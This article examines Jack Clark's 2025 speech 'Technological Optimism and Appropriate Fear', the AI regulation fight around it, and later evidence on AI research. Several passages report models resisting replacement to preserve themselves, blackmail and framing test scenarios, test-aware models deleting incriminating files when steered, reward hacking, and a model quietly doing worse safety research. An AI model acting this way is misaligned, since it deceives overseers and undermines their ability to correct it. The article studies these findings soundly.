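# Jack Clark's "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" and the Dispute It Started

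## The speech, the speaker and the fight over AI rules in October 2025

*Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) is a speech about artificial intelligence by Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Clark gave it in early October 2025 as the closing talk of The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, California, and published the text on 13 October in issue 431 of his newsletter, Import AI. Its central claim is that people now face "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". The more widely circulated version, "a creature, not a tool", is a slightly misleading paraphrase, since Clark calls one of Anthropic's models a tool later in the speech. In a preamble to the published text, he added that his argument does not depend on whether AI systems are sentient. The claim is therefore that advanced AI systems are complex and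 partly unpredictable, and that their makers do not fully understand them.

The Golden Gate Institute for AI, in *The Curve 2025* (2025), announced the conference for 3 to 5 October at Lighthaven, a cluster of converted houses, and planned for 250 guests. Eli Pariser, in *What I Saw Around The Curve*, put the attendance at about 350: heads and scientists of AI laboratories, safety activists, political advisers, lobbyists, journalists and people from civil society. In *Bending the Curve*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who attended, lists Clark's talk as the final one, which puts it on Sunday 5 October. The crowd was unusual. On a board where people could pin their guess at how important AI would turn out to be, most placed it level with the rise of the human species. Only one pin was at the level of electricity and the internet, and the person who had set up the board later explained that it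 was a sample, meant to show people that they could vote that low.

Clark was a journalist before he worked in AI. He wrote about supercomputers and neural networks for publications from The Register to BusinessWeek, according to *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a profile by ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. He joined OpenAI soon after it began, became its policy director, and then left to help found Anthropic. The organisers of The Curve list him as "Co-founder & Head of Policy" in the Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Past editions*, so he was in charge of Anthropic's positions on legislation when he gave the speech. In March 2026, Sarah Heck took over the policy job and Clark became Head of Public Benefit, in charge of the new Anthropic Institute, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) reported. Anthropic built the institute from three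 research teams, which stress-test its models, study how people use them and track their effect on jobs and the economy. Clark still writes Import AI, which goes out weekly to more than 100,000 readers and mostly summarises research papers. He published the speech there as one of its occasional essays.

### The speech

"Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" opens with a memory from Clark's childhood. He would see shapes in his dark bedroom, take them for creatures, and turn on the light to find a pile of clothes or a lampshade. Clark told the audience that the planet is now that room, but the creatures are AI systems and they are still there when the light comes on. He said some people are spending a great deal of money to convince everyone else that the creatures are just clothes on a chair.

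Clark then explained how he had reluctantly come to this view over a decade. In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin at ImageNet, a test of labelling photographs, because its makers had used more data and computing power than anyone before. AlphaGo, a program that learned by playing itself for the equivalent of thousands of years, beat the world's best human at the board game Go. At OpenAI, Clark watched the same approach produce the early language models GPT-1 and GPT-2. The scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, continued to hold, and he would phone Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI colleague who is now Anthropic's chief executive, to say he was worried that Amodei kept being right. His most recent example was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had just released. Its system card, the technical report published with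 the model, showed a jump in signs of situational awareness, meaning that the model sometimes behaved as if it knew it was an AI system or was being tested.

The "optimism" in Clark's title is the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at most tasks, can be built and may arrive soon. It does not imply that the outcome will be good. Clark saw no technical obstacles ahead, and noted that AI companies had spent tens of billions of dollars that year on infrastructure for training. He also hoped people could get such systems to work for them, though he called success uncertain.

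Clark then said he was afraid because AI systems develop more complicated goals as they become more capable, and they behave strangely when those goals do not quite match what people want. He has a friend who has manic episodes and announces plans to work in Antarctica. Clark tells him to sleep on it, but a chatbot might well tell him that he is absolutely right. Clark was also afraid because AI had begun to write parts of the software that trains its successors. This is an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train more capable successors with less and less human work.

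In the last part of the speech, Clark asked people in the field to admit how they feel and to listen to the public, including labour groups and religious leaders. He also invited the public to force companies like his own to publish what they know.

### Training and alignment

Clark described the technology as "more akin to something grown than something made". The phrase refers to how developers train a model. A large language model is a very big mathematical function that takes in text, does arithmetic on it with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and produces a probability for each word (or piece of a word) that might come next.

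The weights start out random, so the model's first predictions are worthless. The developer feeds in a vast amount of text, and at every point the model has to predict the next word. A formula gives each prediction a penalty, which is small if the model gave a high probability to the word that came next and large if it gave a low one. The training program then uses calculus to work out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the penalty, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that helps. It repeats this step an enormous number of times. Since the next word often depends on grammar, facts or the course of an argument, a model has to learn a good deal about all three to predict well, and it does so without a programmer writing any of it in.

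After this first stage, the model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. So the developer trains it further on examples of good answers, and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers to the same request, which are scored by human raters, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Training then shifts the weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Engineers choose the model's structure, the data and the scoring method, but not the weights.

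Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend. It is a different problem from making the system capable, because training pushes the system towards a high score that only stands in for the intention. Clark took his example from "Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild", a post that he and Amodei published at OpenAI in December 2016. Researchers there had trained a program to steer a boat in a racing video game, with the game's score as its reward. The boat never finished the race. It kept driving through a barrel worth a lot of points in the middle of the course, turning hard, bouncing into some walls, catching fire, and coming round to hit the barrel again. The boat scored well and the software had no bug in the ordinary sense, but the reward was faulty because it was for something other than what the designers wanted.

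A chatbot trained to please raters can fail in a similar way, by flattering them. The same issue of Import AI summarized a study of 11 leading models by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. They found that the models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

### Who should make the rules

Clark spoke during an argument about whether American states should be allowed to regulate AI at all. Congress had passed no general AI law, states were writing their own, and some Republicans wanted federal law to override them, which lawyers call pre-emption. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. Sullivan (2025), in *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*, highlighted section 43201(c) of the bill, which barred states and cities for ten years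 from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The ban applied to existing laws as well as new ones. It covered facial recognition and software for hiring or housing decisions as well as generative AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*.

The Senate version tied the ban to federal funding. States would have had to choose between enforcing their AI laws and receiving their share of a $42 billion broadband fund, according to Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat and a leading opponent of the ban, in the committee press release *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. She counted 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general against the plan. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman,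 then agreed on a milder text with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. It cut the ban to five years and let states protect children online and artists' voices if their laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Blackburn abandoned the deal and, a day after making it, proposed an amendment to delete the whole provision.

The Senate adopted that amendment on 1 July by 99 votes to 1 (record vote 363 in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360*, 2025). The Senate was probably less united than the margin suggests. According to the Nashville radio station WPLN, Cruz maintained that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it, and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". Mowshowitz noted in *AI #138 Part 2* that Anthropic had lobbied against the moratorium.

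That left California free to act. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on the largest AI models, and convened a group of experts to advise him, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener based a new, less demanding bill, SB 53, on the experts' report. The state senate gave it final approval on 13 September 2025, by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, six days before Clark's talk. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom presented the law as filling a gap that the federal government had left.

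SB 53 applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The statute sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations for a single model, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

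| Duty | Who has it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it | Large frontier developers | Yearly review; changes public within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | At or before release |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services | All frontier developers | Within 15 days |
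| Warn an appropriate authority of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours |
| Send the state confidential summaries of risks from using models inside the company | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Among other incidents, companies must report when a model deceives its own developer, outside a test, to get around monitoring in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. The law also forbids materially false statements about such risks and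 protects whistleblowers. It does not require a company to get permission before releasing a model, and its penalties are small for firms of this size. Amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

Anthropic supported SB 53. Mowshowitz quotes Clark's explanation that it was "a lightweight, transparency-centric bill" and would produce evidence for later federal rules. Clark thought a federal standard would be a better place for such requirements.

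The White House preferred few rules of any kind. Sriram Krishnan, one of its AI advisers, explained why that October by imagining that officials in 1997 had studied whether web search helps people make biological weapons, declared it a threat to mankind, and handed the technology to America's adversaries. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former PayPal executive, was the lead official on the subject (McKenzie, 2024, *Tech VC to be Trump's PCAST Chair, AI and Crypto 'Czar'*). On 5 December 2024, Trump had named him "White House A.I. & Crypto Czar" and asked him to make America the clear leader in both fields (Trump, 2024, *Statement by President-elect Donald J. Trump*). His title in office was Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, according to Fortune. He served as a special government employee, a status limited to 130 days' service, and left in March 2026 to co-chair the president's council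 of science advisers, according to Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. Sacks attacked Clark's essay within a day of its publication in October 2025.

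## Is AI a creature or a machine?

In Clark's central sentence, the adjectives matter more than the nouns. A language model is arithmetic running on chips in a data centre, so in the everyday sense it is a machine, and Clark does not dispute that. He disputes that it is "simple and predictable". His reasons are scattered through the speech, but they come to an argument in four steps:

1. Developers grow these systems by training them and do not design them part by part.
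2. As a result, developers cannot fully explain what a system does or predict what it will do.
3. As the systems become larger and more capable, they behave more and more as if they were aware of what they are.
4. People who treat such a system as a simple machine will therefore misjudge it, and the mistake is dangerous because the systems are becoming very powerful.

Clark told his audience that anyone who believes the creature isn't real is "guaranteed to lose". That does not follow, because people who misjudge a system can still have safeguards that catch its failures. Only the weaker conclusion, that the mistake is dangerous, is worth testing.

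None of the four steps mentions consciousness, which Clark calls "not load-bearing at all" in his preamble. He regards behaviour that looks like self-awareness as a symptom of something very complex inside the system, and he would find it just as frightening if the model were only playing a part. He spoke more loosely in the speech itself, where he compared AI developers to the owners of a hammer factory who one day hear a new hammer say, with interest, that it is a hammer. He also said of Claude Sonnet 4.5, "I am sure it is coming to life".

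Few people would dispute that developers grow these systems, given how training works. The claim about awareness needs more evidence, and Clark's evidence comes from the Sonnet 4.5 system card.

### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports how often the model remarked that it was probably in a test. The testers call this evaluation awareness, which is narrower than a tool's awareness that it is a tool.

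Most of Anthropic's own figures come from an automated auditor. A model based on Claude Opus 4.1 simulated users and their surroundings in invented scenarios, working from about 400 short instructions, and typically sent Sonnet 4.5 at least 60 messages per investigation. Another copy of Opus 4.1 scored the transcripts, and researchers spent dozens of hours reading them. In about 13% of the transcripts, Sonnet 4.5's responses included a refusal to go along or a remark that the set-up was suspicious. In one case, a simulated user repeatedly stated a strong political opinion, then switched to the opposite one as soon as Sonnet 4.5 added some nuance. The third time this happened, Sonnet 4.5's reply included "I think you're testing me".

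Two outside groups found that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models did. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tried an early version in scenarios where a model learns that its owners will replace it. The model raised the possibility of a test unprompted in 16.6% of cases, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found unambiguous references to testing in 58% of its cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. The institute warned that its numbers are useful only for comparing models, because its scenarios are designed to provoke this kind of behaviour.

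These figures only partly support Clark's third step. When the institute asked the models outright to tell tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did no better than its predecessors, so it had apparently become more likely to mention a test but no better at recognising one. Opus 4.1, from Anthropic's more powerful line of models, also made such remarks less often than Sonnet 4, so the rate does not simply rise with capability. Anthropic did not know what caused the behaviour but suspected its own safety training, which it had extended to situations resembling the tests. Most of the scenarios that prompted these remarks would have seemed odd to a human reader too.

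The more worrying possibility was that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well because it recognised the tests. Anthropic's researchers investigated this by changing the model's internal state. At each point in a text, this state is a long list of numbers, h, and a concept corresponds roughly to a direction, v, in the space of such lists. The researchers identified directions related to fakery, fiction and testing, and suppressed them by replacing h with h − αv as the model worked, where α sets the strength of the suppression. With these directions suppressed, they ran the model through 100 scenarios that could prompt it to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence of its own misconduct while nobody is logging its actions.

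Without the intervention, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing in more than 80% of these scenarios and misbehaved in none. Suppressing the most influential directions raised misbehaviour to 8 or 9%, though most directions gave between 0 and 5%. Suppressing ten randomly chosen features at the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so the effect probably didn't come only from damaging the model. The older Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios with no intervention. In a test about sabotaging research, suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to a few per cent, compared with more than 40% for Sonnet 4. Suppression had no effect in a test about financial crime.

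Recognising tests therefore seems to explain some, but not most, of the model's good conduct. Mowshowitz came to a similar view in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* from different evidence. He pointed out that the model had also improved in situations it could not have told apart from ordinary use.

The testers could not determine how Sonnet 4.5 would act in a realistic, high-stakes situation, or how often it recognises a test without saying so. In one scenario, the unaltered model refused to delete incriminating files without mentioning testing, but it deleted them after the researchers suppressed an internal representation related to testing. They also did not know how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic pointed out that the model need not be scheming, since recognising a test might remind it of its ethical principles.

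### The boat race

Clark's other main example, the boat that never finished its race, is nine years older. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes it. People take the aim of the game, CoastRunners, to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, and added the game to a set of tests for racing programs.

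During training, the program found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after the boat knocked them over. It learned to turn in a large circle, timing each lap to hit all three just as they came back. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the program still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally. The single high-value barrel in Clark's retelling does not appear in the post.

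DeepMind (2020) described the fault more precisely. Designers often add small rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn, but these can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". In a potential-based scheme, each position on the course has a fixed value, and the reward for a move is the new position's value minus the old one's. A boat going in circles would then lose on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. CoastRunners gave the full reward for every hit, so circling became the best strategy.

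In the speech, Clark asked whether that boat differed at all from a language model optimising for a confusing reward that correlates with being helpful. He answered that it didn't, imitating a flattering chatbot.

Clark is right that a score can differ from what its designers intended. In 2016, he and Amodei suggested human feedback as one possible fix, and thought a very small amount might have stopped the boat from circling. Developers later trained chatbots with human feedback, and the chatbots learned to flatter. A rater's approval stands in for helpfulness much as the points stood in for finishing the race. Tests can have the same weakness. In 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-research questions, from 74.72% to 74.01% because a better check found nine more cases where the model got its answer in an unintended way.

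But the boat program had only one number to learn from. By the time reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, including what people mean by helping and by cheating, and its rewards come from many tasks and graders. What it learned earlier affects whether it exploits a faulty reward. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and found it harder than expected to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning. When they trained models directly on examples of cheating, the GPT-OSS family went on to cheat on new problems much more readily than Qwen 3 did.

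In other ways the language model is the harder case. Anyone who watched the boat for a minute could see that something had gone wrong, but a flattering answer looks like a good one to the person it flatters. The boat also behaved the same way whether or not it was being tested, which may not be true of a language model.

### Objections and replies

The fullest case against Clark's picture of AI as a creature appeared before he gave the speech. *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight Columbia essay by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor, presents AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject treating it as "akin to a separate species".

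Narayanan and Kapoor do not think people need to solve alignment first. They would restrict each system's access, monitor it, build in automatic shut-offs, and give it serious responsibilities only after it had proved reliable in smaller ones. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of something important. They regard deceptive models as an engineering problem, one where developers have the advantage of seeing inside the system. On the boat race, they argue that programs built to maximise a single score over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world.

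Much of this is compatible with the claim that AI is a creature. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference that AI is not "just like a hammer or a toothbrush". He added that the normal-technology framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves.

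The underlying disagreement is about whether people can control something they do not understand. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that control without alignment is enough. oliviahelens's *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, it does not follow that AI is a technology like the others.

The Sonnet 4.5 results partly support both sides. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good record in minor jobs is weaker evidence of how it will behave in major ones, and Narayanan and Kapoor's plan relies on such records. But Anthropic measured the problem by looking inside the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor said developers could, and found that the effect was limited.

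Other sceptics say that a model that talks about itself is just imitating its training data. People have written many stories and arguments about self-aware machines, and a system trained to predict text will produce more of them. Some of the features that Anthropic suppressed fit this account fairly well, such as those labelled "Fantasy / fiction", "Living in a simulation or dream" and "Rationalism and AI safety". Clark conceded the point in his preamble. His argument still holds, because the imitation affects what the model does, and the model deleted files that it would otherwise have left alone, but his line about the model coming to life is harder to defend.

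"Grown" and "not fully understood" also describe many things that nobody calls creatures. Farmers grow wheat without designing it, and economists cannot fully explain or predict an economy. These two properties show only that AI systems are complex. Wheat, however, does not carry out instructions or act differently when a situation looks staged. The case for calling AI a creature therefore depends mostly on the claim about awareness, which has the weakest evidence of the three premises.

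The word "creature" also encourages people to imagine motives. Clark did so himself when he said that the boat was "willing" to keep setting itself on fire. Later he called the systems that help to build their successors "increasingly self-aware" and concluded that they would surely come to think about how they might want to be designed. He added that this does not happen today but that he could not rule it out in the future. Even so, his argument in that passage relies on self-awareness, although according to the preamble it does not need to.

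The UK institute's replacement scenarios show how hard it is to read motives from behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 acted to preserve its current state 1.9 times less often than Sonnet 4 and 3.3 times less often than Opus 4.1. When it did resist, it tended to cite security concerns or doubts that the replacement was legitimate, and it often acknowledged its own conflict of interest. Readers may take this for a creature's survival instinct or a machine's overzealous security rule, depending on which they expect, and they cannot settle the question from the transcripts alone. Calling AI a machine can also mislead, because it suggests a device that does what its designers intended, which was not true even of the boat.

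### "An Alien Mind" and the evidence in late 2026

Eleven months after Clark's speech, OpenAI's chief scientist described AI in almost the same words. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that it is "grown more than designed", by repeating a simple optimisation step with an enormous amount of computing power. He compared studying the result to neuroscience. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside the system, he wrote, but they cannot describe its overall behaviour in a way they can fully understand. He also described OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

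Pachocki makes the same claim as Clark about growth and understanding, but he calls AI "alien" for a different reason. He puts little weight on signs of self-awareness and argues instead that machine intelligence comes from a different process than human intelligence, so nobody can assume that it follows human principles by default. He also goes further than Clark on motives, predicting that some AI agents will pursue their own objectives and get people to cooperate by "bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing them". He thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Pachocki knows OpenAI's systems from the inside, so his agreement is some evidence for Clark's view, although he too works for a company that sells AI systems.

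His essay also casts doubt on how testers measure test awareness. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less dependable, partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. The 13%, 16.6% and 58% figures for Sonnet 4.5 include only awareness that the model put into words. If a later model recognised tests just as often but mentioned them less, those figures would fall even though its test awareness had not.

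Anthropic had already encountered a version of this in October 2025 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Willison quotes a passage in which the company declined to publish full results from one set of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. The model's outputs often stated that it was in a test, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised the other scenarios as tests without stating so, so the company did not trust the results as a guide to real behaviour.

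Some evidence also comes from outside staged tests. Pachocki mentions an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of their training. This is close to what Clark had in mind, since the agents had learned a value in some settings and failed to apply it in another.

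Some models misbehave far more often than others. In 2025 Anthropic tested several models on about 52,000 prompts each, using invented settings where a model could blackmail someone, sabotage a competing AI's research or frame a user for a crime. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and models from other developers consistently crossed ethical lines, whereas Sonnet 4.5 took deceptive actions only twice. Developers grow all of these models in broadly the same way, so growing a system does not by itself make it misbehave often. The differences suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce deception, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that it is an engineering problem. However, Sonnet 4.5 was also more likely than earlier Claude models to consider that it might be in a test.

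Good results in one set of tests do not rule out other problems, though. Pachocki had described OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but in November OpenAI reported that Astra had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

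## Optimism, fear and the call to speak openly

Clark calls himself a "true technology optimist" and later in the same speech says he is deeply afraid. The two attitudes are compatible because his optimism is mainly a forecast. He uses "technology pessimist" to mean someone who thinks AGI is impossible, so a person who is certain that AI will kill everyone also counts as an optimist.

Clark's fear comes from the same forecast as his optimism. If AI systems become more capable than almost anyone expects, faults that were funny in a boat-racing program will turn up in systems that do important work. People who share his forecast but not his more guarded hope that AI can be aligned tend to conclude that companies should stop developing it.

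### How much fear is appropriate

Clark gives no measure of how much fear is appropriate. A sensible measure would depend on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and would change with the evidence. Someone who trusted a model completely because it had passed its safety tests would have too little fear, since the model may have detected the tests and behaved differently during them.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warns against "doomerism", by which he means the belief that disaster is inevitable and, more broadly, a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He complains that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people became the loudest, using language that recalled religion or science fiction and calling for extreme actions that the evidence did not justify. Clark's speech is close to that language when it describes a fairytale creature coming to life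 in the dark, but his proposals are much milder, since he mostly wants companies to publish data.

The weakest step in Clark's case for fear is his remark that he cannot rule out AI systems one day having wishes about their own design. This shows only that the probability is above zero, which is true of many things nobody fears. To justify fear, he would also need a reason to think the outcome is fairly likely.

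Clark describes a trend. A few years earlier AI had been useless for developing AI, then it made programmers slightly faster, and by October 2025 it was "AI that improves bits of the next AI". This is evidence about what the systems can do, but it does not show that they will want anything. Still, when a possible harm is very large and the evidence is poor, it makes sense to spend a good deal on finding out more. Clark's inability to rule out the possibility is therefore a better argument for disclosure than for any particular amount of fear.

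### AI that helps to build its successor

The trend is also the part of his case that outsiders can best check. In 2025 Clark cautioned that "self-improving AI" did not yet exist, although tools such as Claude Code were already speeding up developers.

In May 2026, Clark wrote in *Import AI 455* that there was about a 60% chance that a frontier model would be able to train its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance by the end of 2027. He relied on public test results, but warned that each test has flaws and that the overall trend mattered more than any one test. One of his sources was METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

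| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-Bench) | About 2% in late 2023 | 93.9% in 2026 |
| Reproducing a paper's results from its code (CORE-Bench) | About 21.5% in September 2024 | 95.5% in December 2025 |
| Machine-learning competitions, entered offline (MLE-Bench) | 16.9% in October 2024 | 64.4% in February 2026 |
| Length of task a model completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work (METR) | About 30 seconds in 2022 | About 12 hours in 2026 |
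| Speeding up the code that trains a small language model (Anthropic) | 2.9 times faster in May 2025 | 52 times faster in April 2026 |

On the last of these, a human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. The models did less well at a job closer to the real one, further training a small language model to raise its scores on standard tests. The best systems scored 25 to 28%, compared with 51% for versions that researchers at AI companies had trained.

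Clark thinks most AI research is patient engineering, in which researchers make the system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. AI can already do much of that. He did not expect full automation in 2027 because he doubted whether AI could supply the occasional radical idea. He wrote that if it has not happened by the end of 2028, the current approach probably has some fundamental deficiency.

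He also explained why such a system would be dangerous even if it did not want to redesign itself. Suppose an alignment method is 99.9% accurate, and each generation of AI trains the next. Accuracy after n generations is then 0.999^n, which is about 95% for n = 50 and 61% for n = 500. The calculation assumes that errors accumulate and nobody corrects them. Developers who test and repair each generation would do better, though that gets harder if AI systems take over the testing too.

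By October Clark had become less doubtful about AI's creativity. In a lecture to the International Monetary Fund, which Clark (2026) published in *Import AI 477*, he argued that scientific breakthroughs are a test of creativity and that AI systems had begun to pass it. His best example was a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra flagged some of the experts' answers as wrong, and when the experts checked, several were. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

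The best evidence on AI research itself came in November, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. The team examined internal results for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

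The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far it applies to messier work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the comparison period is March 2024 to October 2025, so the speed-up began around the time of Clark's speech. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from continuing.

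Anthropic's own figures look more dramatic. The company stated in an October 2026 securities filing, reported by Infobae, that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's models.

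However, code is a poor measure of progress. Clark told the IMF that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years, yet METR found only about a doubling in pace. Thomas Kwa of METR has argued that a rise in code per engineer overstates the gain in research. Suppose half of a researcher's work is not coding, but tasks such as choosing and interpreting experiments, and AI does not speed up that half. Then even instant, free code could at most double the researcher's output. Kwa noted that others at METR disagree with his model.

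Clark's premise from 2025 has therefore held up well. AI was contributing to its successors then and was contributing far more a year later. His stronger forecast is still unsettled, since people continue to direct most of the research. Anthropic takes the forecast seriously enough to have warned investors that it might "imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to a filing quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #193*. On 10 November the company declared that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

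### Building what one fears

All this makes it harder for Clark to avoid the objection, raised by Doom Debates podcast host Liron Shapira, that someone this afraid should not be building the technology. Clark admits to feeling "a lot of responsibility" for his own role and his company's, but the speech contains no real defence of working at Anthropic.

Clark's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger from AI depends on how people build it. Since many organisations can build powerful AI, he argues, a careful company can lower the total risk by taking part. It can develop safety methods that others copy, publish its analyses of risk, and make good conduct an advantage in hiring. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He reports that after a few such conversations,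 those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

Amodei concedes that this influence is strongest when Anthropic is in the lead, and that its lead speeds up everyone else. He still thinks halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead, people would lose the benefits of AI, and he believes safe AI is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that.

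The argument works only if Anthropic's good example reduces the risk by more than its competition increases it. Amodei's evidence is mostly his own experience of hiring and the company's record of giving up revenue for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. METR found a larger speed-up for Anthropic's models alone than when it included those of other companies, which suggests that the company urging caution may be among those raising the pace. The objection means that Anthropic's case depends on a comparison that nobody outside the company can easily check. It does not show that Clark is insincere, as people can honestly believe that they are the safest of several bad options.

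In 2026, Amodei decided that building carefully was no longer enough. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, that democratic governments and the industry set the pace together, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls.

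Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that the commercial race was making the risks worse, but objected that the proposed remedy came from Anthropic, which was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He argued that the industry should not be left to police itself, even if Amodei's concern was genuine. Amodei's second essay, in November, partly meets this objection by outlining legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier as a whole.

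In the same essay he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay itself therefore barely slows AI. Its value, if any, is as an example that competitors or legislators might follow, which again depends on the Race to the Top.

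### Listening and disclosure

Clark asked less of his audience than Amodei later asked of the industry. He told people at the conference that they had spent a weekend discussing AI and had barely mentioned how they felt, although they were all anxious, excited and worried. He wanted them to admit these feelings and then listen. He described a relative of his wife's, a schoolteacher, who had dreamed of being stuck in traffic behind a car that would not move. The teacher honked and screamed, knowing that it was a robot car and that nothing could be done.

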